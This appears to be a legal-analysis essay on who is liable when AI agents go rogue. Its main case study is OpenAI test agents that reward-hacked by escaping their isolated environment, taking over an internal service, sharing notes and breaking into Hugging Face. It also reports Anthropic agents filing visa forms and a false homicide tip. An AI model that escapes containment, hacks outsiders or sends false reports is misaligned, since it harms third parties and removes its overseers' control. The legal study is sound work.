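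Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he rejected "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool carries out an instruction, people do not treat the tool as the problem. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Ferguson thought audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what they had been told.

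Ferguson's premise fits an agent that a developer orders to attack a computer in a security test, but it fits less well when nobody specified the agent's sub-goals. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database, and doing so went against its written rules. Brinsa argues that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given, so the people who gave it that access can be held responsible. This argument is better than Ferguson's because it does not assume that the agent followed orders.

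Ferguson's record also suggests a narrower position than his speech does. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. "Reason to know" is an objective test that resembles foreseeability. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reports that Ferguson was still urging restraint in April.

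His speech has no legal force, but he enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This weighing of injury against benefits is much like the Hand formula. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* notes that the FTC has used this authority against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. The FTC could try the same approach with a developer that failed to contain its agents.

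On 30 September, a senior FTC official said that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories and planned to demand documents and testimony. Recipients generally have to comply with such demands, and courts can enforce them. The FTC could also act against a company that broke a public promise, and Zweifel-Keegan points out in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that this applies to the commitments AI developers made at the White House that week. But private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, so an injured person could benefit only indirectly, from evidence the agency gathers or from a settlement that requires compensation.

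### Why the hacking law is a poor substitute

Federal prosecutors may struggle to use the main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, when an AI agent breaks into a computer. The Act makes intentional unauthorised access a crime, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A human who did what some agents have done would almost certainly face charges, according to Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, but no human at the AI companies appears to have ordered the break-ins. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to the statute as it stands.

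Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, and that after the third or fourth, another incident is at least "knowing". That stretches the criminal-law meaning of knowledge, since a company can know that something may happen without knowing that it is happening. His argument is much stronger when applied to negligence, because a plaintiff only has to show that a reasonable company would have expected this kind of incident and guarded against it.

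### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic told the government about more incidents. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, 19 of them in August, and a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The State Department said that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems.

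The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, responded the same day. It demanded that all companies developing such systems immediately disclose incidents involving their models, remedy any harm and introduce concrete safeguards against a repeat. The task force wrote, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full.

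The statement probably creates no legal duty by itself. It cited no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories and the government's responsibility for national security. Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how officials would enforce the demand or what penalties would follow. An executive task force generally cannot impose new obligations on private companies by press statement, although the government can pressure them in other ways, such as through its purchasing decisions and the FTC's investigation. Ferguson co-chairs the task force.

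The demand to remedy "any and all harm", whether or not anyone was careless, also goes beyond negligence law. The statement alone would not entitle a victim to damages, but it could help prove breach in a later case. Every large American developer now has public notice that agents under test have sent false information to outside agencies through ordinary web forms. If another agent does so, its developer will have to explain why it still let agents under test submit forms on the live internet without approval.

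## How would a negligence test apply to the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for answers to their test, and nobody had told them to look there. Two lawsuits have followed. Neither pleads negligence, and Hugging Face is not a party to either, so no court is currently set to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. But OpenAI has published enough about the incident to show how a negligence claim by Hugging Face might go.

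### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that stop its commercial products from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, drove most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

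The test includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to score, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and went to get them. This was reward hacking, since the test was supposed to measure whether an agent could find a flaw by itself. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to go outside the test environment.

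Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, obtained internal credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also misused an account at a second company and a program that a customer was running at a third. According to the lawsuit by the nonprofit LASST, about 700 agents took part.

There had been warning signs since May:

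| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on an internal service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of that service | Responders traced an alert to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service | Found the takeover, took the service offline and added restrictions |
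| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, made the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

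Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The disagreement has little effect on a negligence claim because, on every account, OpenAI missed an attack by its own agents while it was happening.

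### Did OpenAI owe Hugging Face a duty?

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, where OpenAI is based, the judge would start by presuming a duty of ordinary care under section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code, then ask whether there was a good reason for an exception. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), the California Supreme Court said that judges should consider foreseeability at this stage for a whole category of conduct and leave the details of the accident to the jury. The category here might be testing agents that are good at hacking, with their usual safeguards off, on computers they could reach the internet from. Harm to other people's computers is an obvious danger of careless testing of this kind.

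Hugging Face's lack of involvement in the test would not prevent a negligence claim, just as Vaughan's lack of involvement with Menlove's haystack did not prevent his. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so they may also have a contract that limits or extends what each can claim.

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from crimes committed by third parties. OpenAI might argue that its agents were third parties, but that argument would be weak because software is not a legal person, and OpenAI built the agents, gave them their task and ran them on its own computers.

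OpenAI would have a stronger argument from policy. Developers need to know how well a model can hack before they release it, and a duty to everyone with a computer on the internet might discourage them from finding out. But a duty of reasonable care would still allow the tests. It would require developers to take reasonable care to contain the model during testing, much as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses has to contain them.

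### What could OpenAI foresee, and when?

The case that OpenAI should have foreseen the breach is much stronger for July than for early May. By early May, developers knew that models cheat on tests, and OpenAI had been publishing research on reward hacking for a decade. But most of the cheating OpenAI had seen involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. OpenAI describes the July breach as the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation, and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

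On 8 May, during training, an agent needed files from the internet but had no access to it. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to break through the restriction and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving one another notes asking for missing files. On 13 May, one agent searched Hugging Face using someone else's exposed credential, because it guessed that its task came from there. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

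OpenAI does not say that anyone understood all this at the time, and it reconstructed much of it after the breach. A jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have noticed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and forbidden internet access. This should have made it clear that the test environment might not contain the agents.

By 5 July, there was much less room for doubt, because staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and responders had connected the activity with ExploitGym more than a week earlier. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incidents did not then grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence for a company, because negligence depends on how a firm arranged its work, as it did for the owner of the *Anna C*. A careful firm makes sure that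 a warning about a dangerous experiment reaches whoever can stop it.

Under the approach to foreseeability described earlier, Hugging Face would only have to show that agents trained to persist and assigned hacking tasks might again get out and attack a computer that held something useful for those tasks. Nobody knew that the agents would target Hugging Face in July or which flaw they would use, but Hugging Face would not have to prove such knowledge.

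### Precautions and their cost

OpenAI could have kept the tests stopped after 5 July until it understood how the agents were cooperating and how many ways out they had. No customer was waiting for the research model, since it was not meant for release. A pause would still have left staff idle and delayed research.

The warnings change the result of the Hand formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs $2 million and that a serious break-in would cause $30 million of harm. If the tests had shown no sign of trouble, the pause might cut the chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.1%, saving

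(0.01 − 0.001) × $30 million = $270,000.

That is far less than $2 million, so it would be reasonable to carry on. After agents have reached the internet and taken over an internal service, the chance without a pause might be 10%, and a pause might cut it to 1%:

(0.10 − 0.01) × $30 million = $2.7 million.

Now carrying on is a breach. The cost of the pause and the size of the possible harm are the same in both cases.

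Another precaution would have been to remove or set aside the tasks that seemed impossible. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could reply that it needed very hard tasks to measure the limits of a strong model, and that a task nobody has solved may still be solvable. But it could have run those tasks separately and monitored them more closely.

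A third precaution was to monitor the agents while they worked. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional review mode in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. It also found that agents given the product's normal instructions and software were less than one-hundredth as likely to attack computers outside their task.

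OpenAI could reasonably argue that a filter that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test, and that even an instruction to be careful might make a model look less capable than it is. But the test did not require OpenAI to let agents attack computers outside the test. A reviewer could have ignored attacks on the assigned target and stopped all others. OpenAI already had such a reviewer, so adapting it would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm that such agents could do.

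### The best case for each side

OpenAI's lawyers would begin with the value of the tests. They would show that the environment had several controls, that agents got past them using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about, and that no company had dealt with anything similar. They would stress the response of 5 and 6 July, when staff took the damaged service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's maker. The agents then got out through a different flaw. The lawyers would argue that OpenAI found a problem, fixed it and was unlucky, and that the warnings look so clear only in hindsight.

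Hugging Face's lawyers would answer that the test existed to find out whether these models could discover unknown flaws, so OpenAI should have foreseen that they might find one in the environment meant to contain them. OpenAI now writes that security teams should assume models may do this, and that no single control is fully reliable. The lawyers would also point out that responders saw the danger on 27 June but advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and that OpenAI resumed just two days after discovering that agents had taken administrator control. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states argued similarly that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was secure and isolated.

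Hugging Face has the stronger argument, at least about the decision to resume. It would be harder to show that running ExploitGym at all was careless, or that OpenAI should have reacted to one failed attempt in early May. The early July fixes help OpenAI because they show that it took the problem seriously, and a jury might accept that competent engineers believed they had solved it. But the engineers had repaired particular weaknesses without working out why agents kept looking for new ones, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Records of the responders' discussions between 27 June and 7 July would probably matter more than anything the agents wrote.

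### OpenAI's later repairs

After the breach, OpenAI cut off the test environment's outside connections, removed the compromised service from it and stopped work on the research model. It is now monitoring models' written reasoning and adding independent layers of security. The fact that OpenAI could do all this in July and August but had not done it in June would not by itself show a jury that it was careless.

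Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code and Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would usually bar the use of later repairs as proof of negligence. A court could still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by OpenAI that it could not have run the tests without outside connections.

The rule against using later repairs to prove negligence still leaves Hugging Face with plenty of evidence. OpenAI imposed the restrictions of 5 and 6 July after the agents took over the internal service but before they reached Hugging Face, so the restrictions are not later repairs for this claim. OpenAI also had the Codex reviewer before the breach. Many courts distinguish a repair from the investigation behind it, so they might admit the factual parts of the technical report. The most useful sentence for Hugging Face may be OpenAI's acknowledgement that, with hindsight, some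 early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI would reply that negligence is not judged with hindsight.

### Causation

If OpenAI had not resumed the tests on 7 July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running. Causation is therefore simple to show if the careless act was resuming the tests. Hugging Face must then prove only that a careful company would have kept the tests stopped for another week.

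Causation is harder to prove if Hugging Face claims that OpenAI should have monitored the agents better, because it must then show that someone would have acted on an extra alert. Responders had already received an alert in June and let the agents carry on. But OpenAI would be reluctant to tell a jury that its staff would have ignored another one too.

The harm was also the kind that made it careless to resume, since agents that had escaped once escaped again and damaged an outsider's security. OpenAI could argue that others share the blame, because users of Hugging Face had left credentials exposed on the internet and Hugging Face's own software had flaws. In California, that might reduce the damages, but it would be unlikely to defeat the claim, since one reason to contain agents is that they might find badly protected systems.

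### Which losses could Hugging Face recover?

Loss may be the weakest part of a negligence claim. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI's account does not describe any lasting damage to Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face's main losses were probably the cost of investigating, replacing credentials and checking its systems, along with any lost business.

Courts may treat these losses as purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) involved a different tort, trespass to movable property. The same court held that a former Intel employee was not liable for sending mass emails to the company's staff, because the messages neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. The time employees lost did not count as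 damage to the computers.

Hugging Face could argue that its case differs from both. OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines and altered a private code repository, whereas the gas company never touched the businesses' property and Hamidi did not break into anything. A court might accept that as interference with property. If it did not, Hugging Face might recover nothing in negligence even if it proved that OpenAI had been careless.

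California's computer-crime statute lets the owner of a computer recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged it, but only from someone who acted knowingly. Hugging Face could therefore recover its losses under the statute only by proving knowledge, which may be impossible, and a negligence claim may not cover those losses.

### LASST's lawsuit

The first suit relies on that statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the suit appeared to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

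Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI broke the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing that access. Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue directly under the Act, so LASST uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over unlawful business practices. LASST seeks an injunction and its legal fees, but does not ask for damages or plead negligence.

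Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice, as long as it was not just preparing to sue. OpenAI may still argue that briefing people about AI risks is LASST's ordinary work.

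LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not doing anything. OpenAI called the breach a serious incident but said the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

### Who knew?

LASST has to prove knowledge, and there are three places to look for it.

A negligence test could consider what OpenAI's employees knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. The events of June and early July give that some support. But knowing that agents had broken into an internal OpenAI service is different from knowing that they were breaking into another company's. If the technical report is right, no employee knew about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended.

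Another possible source of knowledge is the agents themselves. LASST quotes an agent that described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". It also relies on the independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found reasoning in which agents recognised that their actions were out of scope and unethical. A court could treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but it would be a large step to do the same with software that has no legal personality. Experiments have also shown that a model's written reasoning is not always reliable evidence of why it acted.

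The third is the law itself. LASST cites AB 316, California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, and argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did because it both developed and deployed them. The ban may stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because that is an element of the claim.

Legislatures wrote hacking laws for people who break into computers on purpose, and a knowledge requirement protects people who enter the wrong system by mistake. That requirement works badly when the intruder is software and the human fault lies in an earlier decision about testing. A developer that watches its agents less will know less, which makes its defence easier. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but engineers who believed they had fixed a problem were not avoiding the truth. Under Ayres and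 Balkin's proposal, the court would ask whether OpenAI had acted reasonably, which is much easier to answer from the available evidence.

The same difficulty affects the remedy LASST seeks, a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If agents escaped again and nobody noticed, OpenAI could argue that it had obeyed the order. An order to keep certain tests off the internet, or to stop them after an escape, would be easier to enforce.

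### The State of California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, also in San Francisco. It sued under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The complaint does not include a negligence claim, but much of it reads like one. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about how carefully it controlled its experiments, and has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

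Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants an order to stop the practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties. The amount could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person who saw a misleading statement. Hugging Face would probably recover little through the return of money, since California courts generally limit it to what the defendant took from the victim, which excludes the cost of cleaning up.

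Public nuisance fits the breach better than the hacking statute does. California courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so many of the facts that would show a failure to take reasonable care would also be relevant here. The state has difficulty identifying the public right, because one company's servers are private property. California therefore stresses the danger to anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, and points to similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with health information.

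OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained, in a statement that Smalley reproduces, that the state had targeted it alone for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found. That argument would be risky in a negligence case. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless, so OpenAI could be negligent even if it was no worse than its competitors. OpenAI would also find it hard to call the danger unforeseeable after saying that every major laboratory had found it.

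Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Alabama has also opened an investigation. In September, Florida asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit it brought in June.

### Is a second incident judged more severely?

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The visa applications and the false homicide tip that Anthropic reported in October did not require breaking into anything, but a false tip could do more harm than a stolen test answer if police arrested or confronted an innocent person. That person would have suffered a physical injury or a loss of liberty, and so might have a stronger negligence claim than Hugging Face. The authorities would probably have a weaker one, because American courts seldom let public bodies recover the ordinary cost of responding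 to an emergency.

The email purge at Meta, described earlier, is less similar to the Hugging Face breach because the agent harmed its own user. Her precautions would therefore matter as well as the developer's.

The standard of care is the same for a second incident as for the first, but a reasonable company knows more after the first. American courts generally admit evidence of similar earlier incidents to show that a defendant had notice of a danger. An earlier incident, even at another company, raises the probability of harm in the Hand formula and often shows which precaution was missing. Anthropic's models submitted nearly all of their visa applications in August, after OpenAI had disclosed the breach and explained that its agents had gone outside their test. By then, any developer running agents with access to the live internet had reason to check what those agents might do to outsiders.

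How much the earlier incident counts as a warning depends on how similar it is to the later one. The Hugging Face breach was a clear warning about agents that hack their way out of a closed environment, but a less direct one about agents that are allowed to use the internet and then submit false information through a public form. A developer could have copied all of OpenAI's security repairs and still had no check on what its agents entered in forms.

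The Hugging Face breach may not have been OpenAI's first. Constantin reports that the incidents that came to light later include a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If OpenAI should have discovered that attack when it happened, the July breach counts as a repeat.

A second breach could also affect punitive damages. California allows them for conscious disregard of others' safety, but a company pays them only if a senior manager took part in the misconduct, approved it or knew enough in advance. In July, OpenAI could argue that its leaders had not understood the warnings, but it can hardly argue that about another escape of the same kind after publishing its technical report in August.

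## Should developers pay even when they took reasonable care?

Some victims get no compensation under negligence law even when courts apply it perfectly. In the earlier example of an agent that manages customers' records, confirming each deletion still left an expected loss of $6,000 a year. If the company asked for confirmation and the agent destroyed the records anyway, the customers would bear the loss under negligence law, whereas the company would pay under strict liability.

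Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that still occurs. Critics object that this is unfair to the customers and gives the company no reason to run fewer agents.

### How careful, and how much

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something (the care level), such as how fast a motorist drives, from how much of it they do (the activity level), such as how many miles the motorist drives. Steven Shavell analysed the difference in 1980. Under strict liability, a company pays for its precautions and for any harm that remains, so it adopts every precaution that saves more than it costs. Under negligence it adopts the same precautions, because leaving one out would be a breach. But it pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it ignores that harm when it decides how much to do.

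Suppose a developer can deploy its agent at four businesses. Even if the developer takes every reasonable precaution, each deployment causes outsiders an expected loss of $6,000 a year.

| Deployment | Developer's yearly profit | Expected harm to outsiders | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Second | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Third | $5,000 | $6,000 | −$1,000 |
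| Fourth | $2,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 |

Under negligence, the developer goes ahead with all four deployments, because each makes a profit. Under strict liability, it stops after two, because it would pay more in damages for the third than it would earn from it. The net gain is $20,000 from two deployments but only $15,000 from four.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. A jury could decide whether OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, but it would have great difficulty deciding whether 2,000 would have been enough for the test. If OpenAI had expected to pay for any break-in, it would have had a reason to consider whether it could use fewer agents.

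Negligence law has some influence on activity. As Ramakrishnan argues, a company can be careless to release a product that remains too dangerous after every precaution. But this reasoning only helps a court decide whether the company should have released the product, not how widely the company should have used it.

### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. One reason is that negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to people other than the company, since a jury can count those benefits when it decides whether the company acted reasonably. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it may do too little of the activity.

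Suppose each deployment in the table also brings $3,000 of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as users of free software that the agent repairs. The third deployment is now worthwhile, because $5,000 + $3,000 is more than $6,000, but the fourth still is not. Three deployments would therefore produce the largest net gain, $28,000. Negligence leads to four deployments, for a gain of $27,000, and strict liability leads to two, for a gain of $26,000, so negligence comes closer to the best result. If the outside benefit were $2,000 per deployment, strict liability would come closer.

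Nobody has good figures for these benefits, so the argument does not settle which rule is better for AI. By this reasoning, though, strict liability seems easier to justify when the benefits go mainly to the developer and its customers, who can pay more for the product to cover the harm.

Opponents of broad liability argue the same thing less precisely. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that two bills from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would set back American AI and the economy. Abbott thinks strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. His concern is strongest where a machine replaces a human who would be liable only for carelessness. It is weaker for agents that do something new, such as attacking a test environment in groups of 10,000.

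### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. He thinks courts should treat developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

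Courts could disagree about whether AI meets section 20's two conditions. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train the most powerful models. Most agents do office work that rarely puts anyone in physical danger, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might endanger people. A court that applied section 20 would probably have to apply it to particular models or uses, not to AI as a whole.

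Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts look for a specific precaution that the developer failed to take. The most valuable precaution might be research that nobody has done, or a decision to wait until researchers understand a model better. Juries seldom have the evidence to decide how much research a careful company would have paid for. Under strict liability, they would not have to decide this, and the company would have a reason to pay for any research that prevented more harm than it cost.

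In October, Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. The warning fits the federal hacking statute, which requires intent, but a developer that failed to contain its agents could still be liable for negligence. The remaining gap is harm caused by a careful developer's agents.

### Ramakrishnan's changes to negligence

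Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may be unable to prove what a developer did wrong, but would solve the problem within negligence law by having courts adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach.

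Under this doctrine, Hugging Face could take its case to a jury by showing only that OpenAI's agents had broken in. OpenAI could still win by showing that it had been careful. The two scholars disagree about this defense, because Weil would make even a careful developer pay.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This would remove what may be the main weakness in Hugging Face's claim, that its loss was purely financial. It would probably not help Sebastian Heyneman, because a human assistant who promises too much money has made a mistake but has not usually committed a serious wrong.

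Both strict liability and negligence can discourage developers from looking for new risks, as described earlier. Under negligence, knowing about a danger can turn an innocent omission into a breach. Strict liability removes this problem, because a company owes the same compensation whether or not it knew about the danger. But it also gives the company more to fear than under negligence from any record showing that the model caused the injury, because the victim wins once that is shown. Under negligence, a record of thorough testing can at least help the company prove that it took care.

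Neither negligence nor strict liability gives a developer enough reason to do research that mostly helps its competitors, so the case for Ramakrishnan's independent inspectors is much the same under both.

### Harms too large for any company to pay

A company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the most the developer can expect to lose is

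0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

When a developer could pay for only a small part of the harm from a disaster, strict liability does not give it enough reason to take precautions, and negligence may even work better. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million a year and halves the chance of disaster, sparing other people an expected loss of $500 million. Without the precaution, the developer's own expected payment is $50 million under either rule. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the developer only $25 million, so it would not adopt it. Under negligence, a developer that adopted the precaution would owe nothing if the disaster happened, so it would spend the $40 million to avoid the whole $50 million.

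This advantage disappears if courts are bad at judging care. If victims had an even chance of proving that the precaution was missing, the developer's expected payment without it would fall to $25 million, and the developer would again not take the precaution.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. The court would add an amount that reflects the uninsurable risk the developer had taken, meaning the risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The developer would owe this even if nobody at the company had acted maliciously or recklessly.

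Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a related accident that causes $10 million of harm. To make up the missing $950 million of expected liability, the court would have to award

$950 million ÷ 0.10 = $9.5 billion

in punitive damages. If the $40 million precaution halved the chance of both events, it would now save the developer about $500 million a year, which matches the benefit to everyone else.

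The arithmetic is correct, but the award is 950 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and Weil's award would be based largely on possible harm to people who were never hurt. A court would also need to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. That is at least as hard as judging whether a developer did enough research, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

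### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley debated these questions at a hearing. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists five expert witnesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

Hawley described two different standards. According to Liu, he said, "If you break it, you pay for it," which describes strict liability. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying that the makers should be responsible if they make a product "in a reckless kind of way" and it does serious damage. Under that standard, the victim has to prove more than carelessness.

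Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law could already support some claims, but he expected years of confusing decisions. He asked Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also suggested letting victims of agents' cyberattacks sue under the federal hacking law.

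According to Johnson, Ohm observed that the reports on the Hugging Face breach would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison is a good argument for making somebody responsible. It does not show that OpenAI should pay even if it took reasonable care, although an employer would have to do that for a tort that an employee committed on the job.

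Under Ohm's proposal, negligence would govern most of the harms described so far, including deleted files and unwanted sponsorships. This division makes sense because a business can keep a second copy of its data, but people cannot easily insure or protect themselves against death.

Other witnesses focused on prevention. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories, which would help prevent catastrophes that no company could pay for. Several Republican senators worried about competition. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if America did, and Rick Scott of Florida also stressed the need to compete. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely.

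Competition with China is a better argument against a ban than against liability. A company that pays for the damage it does can still develop its models, though perhaps more slowly if the damage is large.

### Four proposals and their standards

| Proposal | When a developer is liable | Harm covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect despite all possible care | Physical, property, financial, reputational and serious emotional harm | Senate bill introduced in September 2025 |
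| AI Agent Accountability Act | No reasonable safeguards, if the developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Harm from hacking | Announced in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | The agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Harm to third parties | House draft released in October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | A frontier model causes a catastrophe, however careful the developer was | Catastrophic harm only | Model text published in July 2026 |

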